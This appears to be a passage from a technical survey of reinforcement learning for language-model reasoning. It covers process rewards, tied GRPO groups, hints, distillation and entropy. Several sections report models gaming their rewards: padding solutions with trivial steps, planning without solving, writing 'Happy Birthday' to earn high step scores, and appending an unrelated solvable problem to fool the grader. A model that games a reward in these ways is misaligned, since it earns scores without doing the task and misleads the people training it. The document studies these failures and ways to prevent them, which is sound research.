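Ng and colleagues also showed that the form is necessary, because any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy look best unless the trainer knows more about the problem. They traced some well-known failures to rewards of this other kind. In one, which Klassen's 2016 slides on the paper describe, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in circles instead. It earned a reward for moving closer and received no penalty for moving away, so each lap earned more reward.

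### How padding pays

A bonus for each correct step has the same flaw. Suppose a correct final answer earns 1 and each step the PRM marks correct earns another 0.1. The model starts with a 0.5 chance of solving the problem. It can write a short solution, pad that solution with 16 trivial steps such as "12 is an even number", or write 50 trivial steps and never answer.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Expected total with a bonus per step | Expected total with changes in potential |
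|---|---|---|---|
| 4 useful steps | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 useful and 16 trivial steps | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 50 trivial steps, no answer | 0 | 5.0 | −0.5 |

With the bonus, the best policy is to write true statements for as long as the length limit allows. The PRM makes no mistakes in this example, so a more accurate one wouldn't help. Rewarding changes in potential instead gives the trivial steps nothing and penalizes failing to answer by 0.5.

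Some simple fixes solve only part of the problem. Posterior-GRPO, a method for code described in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), gives process rewards only when the program runs correctly. A similar rule here would reduce the third answer's total to zero, but the padded solution would still receive $0.8\times(1+2.0)=2.4$, compared with $0.8\times(1+0.4)=1.12$ for the short one.

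Averaging the rewards over the steps removes the gain from adding steps to an answer with no mistakes. But if one of five steps is wrong, adding 15 trivial correct steps raises the share of correct steps from 80% to 95%.

The sign of the scores can also affect how many steps the model writes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the logarithm of the PRM's probability as a possible step reward. This logarithm is never positive, so each extra step lowers the total reward unless the PRM is certain of it. If the PRM gives every step a probability of 98%, a four-step solution loses 0.08 in total and a 20-step solution loses 0.40. Training can then encourage the model to skip or merge steps.

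### Padding in real training runs

Rahman and colleagues observed this kind of padding when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. In one version, the share of steps marked correct made up 40% of the reward, and the PRM's assessment of the whole solution made up the other 60%. The model learned to break simple operations into many small steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps early in training to 39 later, with additions spread over several intermediate calculations. This version did worse than the other ways they compared of using the PRM.

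GRPO's normalization can magnify the small gain from padding enough to have this effect. Suppose every answer in a group gets a favorable verdict and contains one step marked wrong. Half the answers have 19 steps and the other half have 39, so their rewards are about 0.979 and 0.990. GRPO turns these into advantages of −1 and +1, the same size as in a group where half the answers are right and half are wrong.

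Another formula, which gave each correct step in a $K$-step solution a reward of $1/K$, had the opposite effect. The model put its whole solution into one step, which received the full reward if it was correct.

Padding also occurs outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and gave it a process reward when they resembled human ones. When the reward measured recall, the share of the human points that the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also counted precision worked for longer, but late in training the model began repeating identical critiques. The process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. To prevent this, the researchers told the scorer to check for repetition before comparing the critiques.

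### From the sum to the minimum

Cheng and colleagues trained a model using a PRM's scores as the main training signal, with positive scores for good steps and negative scores for bad ones. They first added up the scores in the standard way, and training collapsed at about step 25. By step 80, the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. A version that also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems collapsed at the same point.

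The PRM gave high scores to steps in which the model planned its approach and low scores to mistakes in the solution that followed. Planning therefore added more to the summed reward than attempting a solution, and the model learned to plan without ever solving the problem. Padding with trivial arithmetic is a slightly different failure, but it also raises the reward by adding high-scoring steps to the sum.

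Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. They took the idea from reranking, where researchers often judge a solution by its worst step. If step $w$ has the lowest score, every step up to and including $w$ gets that score as its return, and later steps get zero. In practice, PURE rescales the scores and leaves the rest of the algorithm as it was:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i.$$

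At the paper's temperature of $T=0.1$, almost all the weight falls on the worst step. For example, if four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7, summing the original scores from each step onward gives returns of 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, so even the bad step has a positive return before any baseline is subtracted. The rescaled scores are almost exactly 0, 0, −0.6 and 0, which gives returns of about −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 0. Extra steps with high scores therefore add almost nothing to the return.

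The researchers trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. In the combined version, the PRM scored answers to all the problems, and a checker also marked the final answers to about 800 of them. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Final answers only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
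| PRM only, minimum | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| PRM and a tenth of the answers | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

The combined version's five-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from one small benchmark, AMC 2023, where it scored 82.5% and final-answer rewards scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, it averaged 46.0% and final-answer rewards averaged 45.3%. The advantage is more convincing on the other two models, where the lead exceeds three points even without AMC 2023. The PRM versions matched the accuracy of final-answer rewards on MATH-500 in about 30% as many training steps, not counting the human labels and computation the PRM required.

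All the scores come from each run's best saved checkpoint, which matters most for the PRM-only version because it later failed too. At about step 270, the model began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these openings high scores even though no solution followed. This happened in every PRM-only experiment. The minimum removes the gain from padding, but it isn't a change in potential, so the policy that maximizes it may not be the one that solves the most problems.

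The minimum can also favor short answers. If the PRM wrongly gives a low score to 5% of correct steps, a correct four-step solution has an 81% chance of avoiding any such error, compared with 36% for a 20-step solution. Cheng and colleagues found a stronger bias toward fewer steps when they subtracted a baseline at every step. Between two answers with the same total reward, the one with more steps lost more, and the model ended up writing one enormous step. They avoided this by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum length.

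Before PURE appeared, DeepSeek's researchers had decided against PRMs. Cheng and colleagues note that the 2025 DeepSeek-R1 paper lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts, and they also cite it on the danger of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task. PURE's results support this concern, since a different formula delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it while the PRM was the only source of reward.

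### Reading step scores from two language models

Implicit process rewards need no step labels at all. The scorer is a language model $\pi_\phi$, trained alongside a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the reward for each token is

$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

This has the same form as PPO's per-token KL penalty, but it is used as a reward. A step's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards.

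To see why this ratio can measure progress, suppose the reference model finishes an answer many times from state $s$, and let

$$V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{R/\beta}\mid s\right]$$

be a kind of average score that gives extra weight to the best endings. The policy that maximizes the score $R$ minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ makes each answer more likely than the reference does by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$. Working out the probability of a single token from this gives

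$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

For the best policy $\pi^*$, the log-ratio is thus a change in potential. Filler tokens get almost no reward, because both models give them about the same probability. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) proves that, for text, each reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function, which gives the value of each possible next token if the model acts optimally afterwards. In principle, then, the correct total rewards for all possible answers would also determine how to divide the credit among the tokens. But training data contain only a few answers per problem, so the division is still partly a guess.

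*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained models to score reasoning steps using only labels for whole answers. The training data covered 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. Adding step-level data did not further improve the models' ability to choose the best of several answers.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning in a method called PRIME. The policy generates several answers to a problem, a checker marks the final results, and $\pi_\phi$ is updated using those marks. The advantage combines the implicit rewards with the outcome reward, using the other answers as a baseline (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). Because $\pi_\phi$ keeps training on the policy's latest answers, if the policy finds a new way to earn high process rewards with wrong results, those answers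 become negative examples. Cui and colleagues say that estimating step values from continuations instead takes about ten times as many rollouts.

PRIME improved on the supervised model it started from by 15.1% on average across several reasoning benchmarks. This gain includes whatever the outcome reward would have achieved alone. The final model also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with a tenth of the training data. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, PRIME's model averages 48.9%, close to the 48.3% they got with final-answer rewards on the same base model. In Rahman and colleagues' comparison, PRIME's model averages 43.6% across six benchmarks, against 43.9% for final-answer rewards. The training data differed, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the implicit rewards, but any lasting advantage in accuracy looks small.

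PRIME works only with right-or-wrong outcomes. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the approach to agents by training the scorer on pairs of better and worse attempts at the same task. The method scores whole actions and uses a recent copy of the policy as its reference model.

### Where later gains came from

Rahman and colleagues report one of the largest gains over final-answer rewards. Their best PRM generates reasoning about each step, then scores the whole solution. Training on that score gave an average of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for rewards based on matching the known answers. But every token in a solution gets the same advantage from this single score. The gain may come from better judgments of whole solutions, so it doesn't show that assigning credit to individual steps or tokens helps.

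Their most direct test of finer credit kept each solution's advantage but limited which steps it updated. If the advantage was positive, only steps marked correct were updated, and if it was negative, only steps marked incorrect were. This rule raised average accuracy on MATH-500 and two years of the AIME from 41.1% to 44.0%. If the whole gain came from the AIME, it would amount to fewer than three extra problems. Without a penalty on steps, the model trained this way also learned to pad its solutions. The PRM judged the longer solutions less reliably and marked few of their steps as wrong.

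The model also learned to exploit the verdict by appending an unrelated problem that it could solve, which received full marks from the PRM. Accuracy on the real problems fell to almost zero. The researchers stopped this by enforcing a strict answer format.

Another safeguard is to remove the process reward partway through training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with process rewards for behavior such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its work. With a fixed weight on these rewards, the agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped before producing a final result, and its outcome reward began to fall after update 30. When the weight was reduced to zero between updates 20 and 30, the agent reasoned at greater length and reflected more often, but its average score on three types of task was only slightly higher than that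 of GRPO with outcome rewards alone (0.568 compared with 0.559).

These methods differ from the early failures mainly in how they limit the process reward. PURE's combined version and PRIME both still check final answers, the video-editing agent finishes training on the outcome reward alone, and Rahman and colleagues' main result uses one bounded verdict per answer. A PRM's accuracy on fixed tests is a poor guide to how training will go without such limits. Cheng and colleagues' PRM scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best result published with the benchmark, but training on the sum of its scores collapsed within 25 steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) therefore argues for judging PRMs by how well policies learn from them.

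## Groups in which every answer gets the same score

In GRPO, the answers in a group often all earn the same reward, whether they are all correct or all wrong. Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, these answers get zero advantages and add nothing to the policy gradient. If the loss includes a KL penalty, that term still applies, so a tied group can only pull the model back toward the reference model.

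A tie usually does little harm when every answer is correct, because the model has almost nothing left to learn from that prompt. Ties matter more when every answer is wrong, because the model can't yet solve those problems, and they are often the ones its developers most want it to learn.

### How often groups tie

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$. All $G$ answers in a group are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of a group with both kinds is

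$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

| Chance of a correct answer | Mixed group, $G=8$ | Mixed group, $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | about 100% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the model solves 95% of the time produces tied groups as often as one that it solves 5% of the time. Larger groups tie less often, but they don't reduce the average number of answers the model must write to get a mixed group. At $p=0.01$, that number is about 104 with groups of eight and about 135 with groups of 64.

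*No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports that tied groups made up roughly 30% to 99% of each batch in two training runs, one with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH and the other with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the harder DAPO-Math-17k dataset. Ties were most common at the start, when the model failed many problems completely, and near the end, when it had mastered many.

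Groups with tied scores take as long to generate as any others. Generating answers took about half the time of each training step in Le and colleagues' runs. The share can be higher for agents, and *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports about 95% in its setup.

### Discarding ties or predicting them

*DAPO* uses dynamic sampling, which discards tied groups and keeps drawing prompts and generating answers until the batch is full of groups whose scores differ.

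Dynamic sampling increases the number of groups with mixed scores in a batch without changing each prompt's expected share of them. A prompt with an 8% chance of producing a mixed group passes the filter 8% of the times it is drawn, and it would contribute to an ordinary GRPO batch equally often. On average, the filtered update therefore points in the same direction as an update from a larger unfiltered batch. It is less noisy than an update from an unfiltered batch of the original size, but the trainer has to generate and score extra groups that it then discards.

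GRESO tries to save that computation by skipping prompts before the model answers them. In *Act Only When It Pays*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that if a prompt's answers all got the same score in one pass through the data, they were likely to do so again in the next few passes. GRESO uses each prompt's past scores to decide, with some randomness, whether to skip it.

Whether filtering helps depends on whether the comparison with GRPO fixes the number of rollouts or the number of gradient steps. Le and colleagues ran both filters each way. Matching GRPO's gradient steps took roughly three to five times as many rollouts. The table shows their accuracy, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

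| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1% | 49.9% |
| Dynamic sampling, equal rollouts | 30.6% | 35.1% |
| GRESO, equal rollouts | 29.6% | 35.9% |
| Dynamic sampling, equal gradient steps | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| GRESO, equal gradient steps | 32.4% | 49.0% |

When given the same number of rollouts as GRPO, both filters scored 14 to 15 points lower on the larger model, probably because they made only a third to a fifth as many updates. The usual optimizers rescale gradients by their recent size, so GRPO can still take normal-sized steps when most groups in a batch are tied. When the number of steps was equal instead, the filters scored one or two points higher than GRPO on the small model and no higher on the large one. GRESO also needed far more rollouts than GRPO to reach the same number of steps, so it must have failed to predict many ties.

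This comparison is somewhat unfair to filtering. Le and colleagues kept the batch at 512 prompts, but a filter that removes three quarters of the groups could use a batch a quarter of the size and make as many updates as GRPO from the same number of rollouts. They were also testing the filters as alternatives to their own method.

Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEEPS*, measured the cost in rollouts and hours for two Qwen2.5-Math models. Scores are averages over six benchmarks.

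| Method | 1.5B: score | Rollouts | Hours | 7B: score | Rollouts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0 | 573K | 6.8 | 45.2 | 369K | 12.1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 38.0 | 1,260K | 10.4 | 45.6 | 768K | 16.4 |
| DPS | 38.2 | 573K | 7.0 | 45.8 | 369K | 12.7 |
| LEEPS | 39.2 | 573K | 6.8 | 47.5 | 369K | 12.1 |

Dynamic sampling used more than twice as many rollouts and gained a point or less. DPS, which predicts useful prompts from their history, did slightly better without extra sampling, but it repeatedly chose from a narrow set of prompts and left much of the data unused. LEEPS draws each batch from two pools. The first contains prompts whose last group had mixed scores, and LEEPS favors those with a success rate near one half. The second contains new prompts and prompts whose answers all got the same score last time. LEEPS chooses from this pool using the success rates of similar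 prompts. It treats two prompts as similar if the model's internal states at the end of each are close.

Other results also favor prediction. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) matched dynamic sampling's performance using 31% to 34% as many rollouts. *CERO* (2026) tested its predictions of reward variance on 32,000 groups and found a correlation of 0.971 between the predicted and observed averages of seven bins. This shows that the predictor ranks broad classes of prompts well, but it is only weak evidence of accuracy on any one prompt.

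A trainer can also start generating answers to a prompt before deciding whether to continue. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) generates a few trial answers per prompt and uses the remaining rollouts only on prompts with a suitable success rate. Its thresholds keep more hard prompts than easy ones, because hard prompts are likely to become more informative as the model improves and easy ones less informative. *Selective Rollout* stops agents partway through a task if all the attempts in a group have taken the same actions so far, on the assumption that they will end the same way.

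All these methods save computation on problems that the model sometimes solves, but they cannot find a mixed group for a problem that it never solves.

### What a bonus and a penalty would add

A trainer could keep a tied group and give every answer in it an advantage of +1 if all were correct or −1 if all were wrong. Training would then always make correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, which seems to recover information that GRPO does not use.

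The average effect is simple to calculate. A correct answer gets the bonus only if the other $G-1$ answers are also correct, which has probability $p^{G-1}$. The answers are independent, so the bonus contributes on average

$$p^{G-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y\text{ correct}\}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=p^{G-1}\,\nabla_\theta p,$$

where the expectation equals $\nabla_\theta p$ because it is the policy gradient for a reward of 1 or 0. In the same way, the penalty contributes $-(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla_\theta(1-p)$, which equals $(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla_\theta p$. Together they add

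$$\big(p^{G-1}+(1-p)^{G-1}\big)\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

This has the same direction as the prompt's ordinary gradient. The rule therefore changes how much each prompt counts but, on average, adds no new information about how to solve it. When $G=8$, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation gives $\nabla_\theta p$ a weight of 7/8 for every prompt. The rule adds 0.93 to that weight at $p=0.01$, about doubling it, but only 0.016 at $p=0.5$.

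If $p$ is truly zero, the average contribution is also zero, because the gradient of $p$ vanishes there. The penalty still lowers the probability of whichever wrong answers the model sampled, but that probability moves to other wrong answers, so each update is pure noise.

When the probability $p$ of a correct answer is small but positive, the updates are still mostly noise. The gradient $\nabla_\theta p$ equals $p$ times the average log-probability gradient of the correct answers, so at $p=0.01$ the signal is about a hundredth of what one correct answer would provide. The noise comes from the gradients of the wrong answers, which don't shrink with $p$.

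The calculation assumes fresh samples and equal weight for every token. GRPO violates the second assumption because it divides by answer length. A uniform penalty then makes long wrong answers more likely than short ones, as in the earlier stopping example, even if no answer could succeed. Le and colleagues' method, RL-ZVP, scales each token's bonus or penalty by the model's uncertainty at that token.

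### Giving hard prompts more weight

Changing the weights of prompts may be useful in itself. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, give more weight to prompts with low success rates. In their simplest scheme, Linear-R, the advantage of an answer with reward $r_i$ is

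$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\hat p}{\hat p},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers in the group. With one correct answer out of 16, that answer gets +15 and each wrong one gets −1, compared with about +3.9 and −0.26 under GRPO. A wrong answer always gets −1, and the scheme extends this to groups with no correct answer at all. An all-correct group still gets zero, so Linear-R contains the penalty from the rule above but not the bonus.

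Heckel and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B, which had no prior reinforcement learning, on arithmetic puzzles in which the model must write an equation with a given result. Linear-R and a related scheme, Plateau-R, raised accuracy from about 2.5% to 80%, while GRPO and two other methods stopped at about 74%. All the methods performed similarly for the first 150 to 200 steps. After that, many hard puzzles remained, and only the asymmetric schemes kept improving on them. Three runs of Linear-R gave similar results, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

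When Heckel and colleagues removed the penalty for all-wrong groups from Plateau-R, training became less stable and accuracy fell, though it stayed above GRPO's. The penalty's effect on the average gradient doesn't explain this well, because with 16 answers per group the penalty supplies at most about one seventeenth of the average weight that Plateau-R gives a prompt. The mixed groups supply the rest. The penalty may help in ways that a single-update calculation misses, such as by discouraging the model from repeating the same failed approach over many steps.

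In the next experiment, Llama-3.1-8B started with an accuracy of 1.3% on GSM8K, so all-wrong groups dominated the gradient and the noise from the penalty became a problem. Heckel and colleagues had to switch the penalty off for the first 50 to 100 steps, after which Plateau-R did slightly better than GRPO. On two models that already solved 30% to 40% of their training problems, the choice of weights made no noticeable difference.

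Their theory suggests a reason. They assume that a prompt's success rate $p$ grows at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)\,\omega(p)$, where $\omega$ is the prompt's weight, and look for the weight that reaches a target fastest when the total weight is fixed. If time is measured in updates, the best weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is GRPO's weight. If time is measured in rollouts, the best weight is $1/(p\sqrt{1-p})$, because a model with success rate $p$ needs about $1/p$ attempts to find a success. This gives hard prompts far more weight. The second measure matters mainly when successes are rare.

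Giving rare successes more weight can also reinforce correct answers reached by luck. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on one problem at a time, with ten problems from each of three difficulty levels. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved its accuracy on other problems. The effects of hard problems varied widely, and some of these problems left the model worse than before training. In one case, the model had correctly answered a geometry problem with just the number 40, and training reinforced answering without reasoning. In experiments that trained on whole groups of problems, easy and medium ones together produced better results than the full dataset.

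Heckel and colleagues found gains on puzzles where the answer is an equation that must reach a target number, so a correct answer is hard to produce without doing the arithmetic. The answer to a geometry problem is much easier to guess when it is just a number. The case for upweighting rare successes is therefore stronger when a checker tests the work itself.

### Easier problems that teach the missing skill

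Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a task that it never solved at the start. The prompt describes a graph in which ten paths of ten nodes each lead out from a center, and the model has to write out the path from the center to a given endpoint. The graph appears only as a list of connections, so the model has to try paths and backtrack. The model's success rate stayed at zero with all four training methods they used.

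Dr. GRPO failed because the answers within each group all got the same score, so every advantage was zero. VinePPO also failed, because none of the continuations it sampled succeeded, so every step got zero credit.

A third method, Rewarding Progress, takes the continuations from a different model, called the prover. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs, and these gave nonzero credit to between 50% and 60% of steps. The trained model still solved nothing and often repeated characters until it reached its length limit. Prakash and Buvanesh think the provers behaved too differently from the model, so a step that helped a prover might not help the model.

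The last method trains the model to get at least one of $N$ attempts right, which should encourage varied answers. When failure is nearly certain, its formula gives wrong answers very large negative weights, and these also made the model repeat itself. A stronger KL penalty stabilized training but didn't produce any successes.

All four methods worked on graphs with three paths of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. VinePPO took fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO on these graphs. Finer credit assignment therefore sped up learning once the model got some answers right, but it couldn't produce the first correct answer.

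Dr. GRPO eventually solved the hard graphs, with no change to the algorithm, when the training data also included an equal number of easier graphs with five paths of five nodes. The model must have learned how to search from the smaller graphs and then used that skill on the hard ones. The weaker of the two provers, which had trained only on the smaller graphs, solved about 65% of the hard ones.

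Easier graphs helped only when they required the same skill as the hard ones. With two paths of five nodes, the model learned to try two branches and then commit to an answer. With five paths of two nodes, it could look up the answer directly, without backtracking. In both cases it learned to solve the easy graphs but none of the hard ones. A curriculum that ranks problems only by success rate would not account for the skills they require.

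The study covers one small model and an artificial task whose easier versions are obvious. Prakash and Buvanesh expect the result to hold for other models, but it may be hard to tell which easier problems exercise the skill needed for a research-level mathematics problem.

### Hints and candidate answers

Developers can also make the problem easier by adding a hint. If the model solves the hinted version in some attempts but not others, the scores differ and GRPO works as usual. A hint can be the opening steps of a known solution or advice from a stronger model, and developers can also give a series of hints that reveal progressively more. The model doesn't get hints after training, so what it learns with them has to carry over to problems without them.

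In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a second model to write hints that are likely to help the first model learn to answer without them. For each all-wrong group, this hinter takes the question, one failed attempt and the correct solution, and writes several hints. The first model then answers the question again with each hint. Hints that give away the answer or a key calculation are penalized, so suggesting that the model factor an expression is better than giving it the factors. Other hints get a higher reward if they produce a group with both right and wrong answers and if the right answers don't depend too much on the hint.

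Xia and colleagues measure this dependence by comparing the probabilities of an answer $y$ with the hint $h$ and without it. Averaged over the correct hinted answers, the hint reliance is

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,h)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right].$$

A model's chance of success without a hint, $p$, is provably at least $p_h e^{-\rho}$, where $p_h$ is its chance with the hint. If the hint raises the chance to 0.5 and $\rho=2$, the model has at least a 6.8% chance of succeeding without it. With $\rho=10$, this lower bound falls to about 0.002%.

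The inequality describes the model before the update, although Xia and colleagues read it as a guarantee that learning will transfer. It implies that a hint with low reliance can only work on a problem the model already had a reasonable chance of solving without it. If the true chance of a correct answer is 0.001 without a hint and 0.5 with one, $\rho$ must be at least 6.2 however good the hint is. Xia and colleagues also divide each log-ratio by the answer's length, so the bound no longer applies to the number they use. The score is still a sensible way to choose between two hints for the same question. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they report better results than GRPO and earlier hint methods, but their method requires a full group of new answers for every valid hint.

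*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts possible answers into the prompt instead. Its method, ZPPO, uses a 27-billion-parameter teacher model and makes two new versions of every question that the student gets right less than half the time. One version adds a correct answer from the teacher and a wrong one from the student, unlabeled and in random order. The other adds the student's wrong answers, all labeled as wrong. The student then writes a new group of answers to each version.

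In ZPPO, the student trains only on text it wrote itself. If it trained on the teacher's answers as though they were its own, the policy-gradient formula would no longer hold, because the student might almost never write those answers. ZPPO also keeps hard questions in a buffer and repeats each one until at least half of the student's answers to it are correct or newer questions replace it.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models on questions about images and tested them on 16 benchmarks with images and 10 with text only. They compared ZPPO with GRPO and with distillation, which trains the student to match the teacher's token probabilities. All three methods used the buffer.

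| Method | 0.8B, images | 0.8B, text | 2B, images | 2B, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 25.2 | 56.8 | 45.3 |
| Distillation on the student's answers | 42.3 | 23.2 | 58.0 | 43.8 |
| GRPO | 45.5 | 28.7 | 59.2 | 47.4 |
| ZPPO | 50.3 | 33.1 | 62.0 | 50.4 |

Removing the buffer or either type of rewritten question lowered the average scores at every model size. ZPPO's gain over the untrained model on images was smaller for larger models, falling from 9.3 points at 0.8B to 2.8 at 9B. On text, the smallest model improved most over GRPO on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 25.5% with GRPO and 42.4% with ZPPO. On AIME 2025, it solved one problem in 30 before training and did no better after GRPO or ZPPO.

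The results don't show how much of the gain came from all-wrong groups, since ZPPO also rewrites questions that the student sometimes gets right. GRPO had no teacher and no extra groups for the rewritten questions, so part of ZPPO's lead may come from the teacher's help and the extra computation.

### Token scores from a teacher

Distillation can also provide a signal that doesn't depend on rewards. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher gives the probability that it would have chosen each token. The advantage of token $t$ is

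$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

A token gets a score of about +1.1 if the student gave it a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.6, and about −2.3 if the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05. These scores differ from token to token even if every answer in the group is wrong.

Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Distill Where You Fail*, tested which problems are most useful for distillation. They distilled a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, using either all 57,000 mathematics problems, the about 9,000 that the student had failed in all eight attempts, or the about 2,000 of those that the teacher had solved in all eight. The smallest set, under 4% of the data, gave the best results.

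The paper's method, RSTG, therefore applies distillation only to groups where every answer is wrong and uses GRPO for the rest. It multiplies the teacher's scores by the teacher's own success rate on the problem, and it updates only the tokens where the student's predictions were uncertain or differed most from the teacher's. These scores are mostly negative because the teacher assigns low probability to most of the student's tokens. To balance them, RSTG also trains the student to imitate correct solutions written by the teacher.

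The table compares RSTG with GRPO alone and with a simple sum of GRPO and distillation on all problems. The averages cover four mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

| Student | Subject | GRPO | GRPO plus distillation | RSTG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mathematics | 51.6 | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 64.9 | 63.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.7 |
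| Qwen3-1.7B | Code | 60.0 | 64.6 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 71.6 | 79.0 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Code | 51.9 | 61.6 | 63.5 |

Han and colleagues argue that the simple sum fails because it pulls the student toward the teacher too quickly and stops it from exploring. The mathematics results for the two Qwen3 students fit this explanation. In programming, however, the simple sum beat GRPO by 4.5 to 9.6 points. This was most of RSTG's gain over GRPO, achieved without selecting problems or tokens. Across the six comparisons, selection and imitation together added 0.9 to 4.0 points to the simple sum.

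Lee and colleagues trained on all their questions, not only the ones their students failed, which may also explain why distillation lowered the students' text scores. The students could already answer many of the questions, and a small student may lose general ability by copying a much larger model on those. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

A model can also act as its own teacher, which is called self-distillation. It first answers the question without help, then scores each token of its answer after reading the correct solution, a verified line of reasoning or written feedback. This requires no larger model, and the scores still vary within a group whose answers are all wrong. Han and colleagues, who use a separate teacher, say that existing combinations of reinforcement learning and self-distillation tend to fail on a wider range of models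 and tasks.

If the extra information is a hint, the token scores add up to the log-ratio that Xia and colleagues use to measure hint reliance. They calculate this ratio for correct answers written with the hint, and take a high value as a sign that the model may not be able to reproduce those answers without it. Self-distillation calculates the ratio for answers written without the hint and uses it as the reward. A token can score high because it is a good step, or because it would make sense only to someone who had already seen the solution.

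## Entropy, confidence and votes as substitute signals

Hints, teachers and reference solutions can provide a training signal for a tied group, but someone has to supply them. A trainer can instead take the signal from the model itself. The model computes a probability for each possible next token at every position, and these probabilities measure its confidence. The trainer can also count the model's answers to one prompt as votes. Neither signal needs extra sampling, because training has already produced the answers.

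### Entropy and the tokens that matter

Token entropy measures how unsure the model is about the next token:

$$H_t=-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 2.30 if ten are.

In 2025, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* argued that a minority of high-entropy tokens produces the gains from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Many of these tokens are connecting words or points where the reasoning could branch. Its method updates the model using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy.

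A simple calculation shows why this could work. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and the choice changes the chance of success by $d$. The root mean square of the credit is then $d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is at most 0.5 for an even choice and at most 0.1 when the model is 99% sure, so leaving out near-certain positions usually loses little. However, an entropy filter skips rare mistakes. If the model writes the token it gave a 1% chance, the credit can be close to −1, even though the entropy at that position is only 0.06. The mask in Segment Policy Optimization would keep that token because it selects tokens by their own probability.

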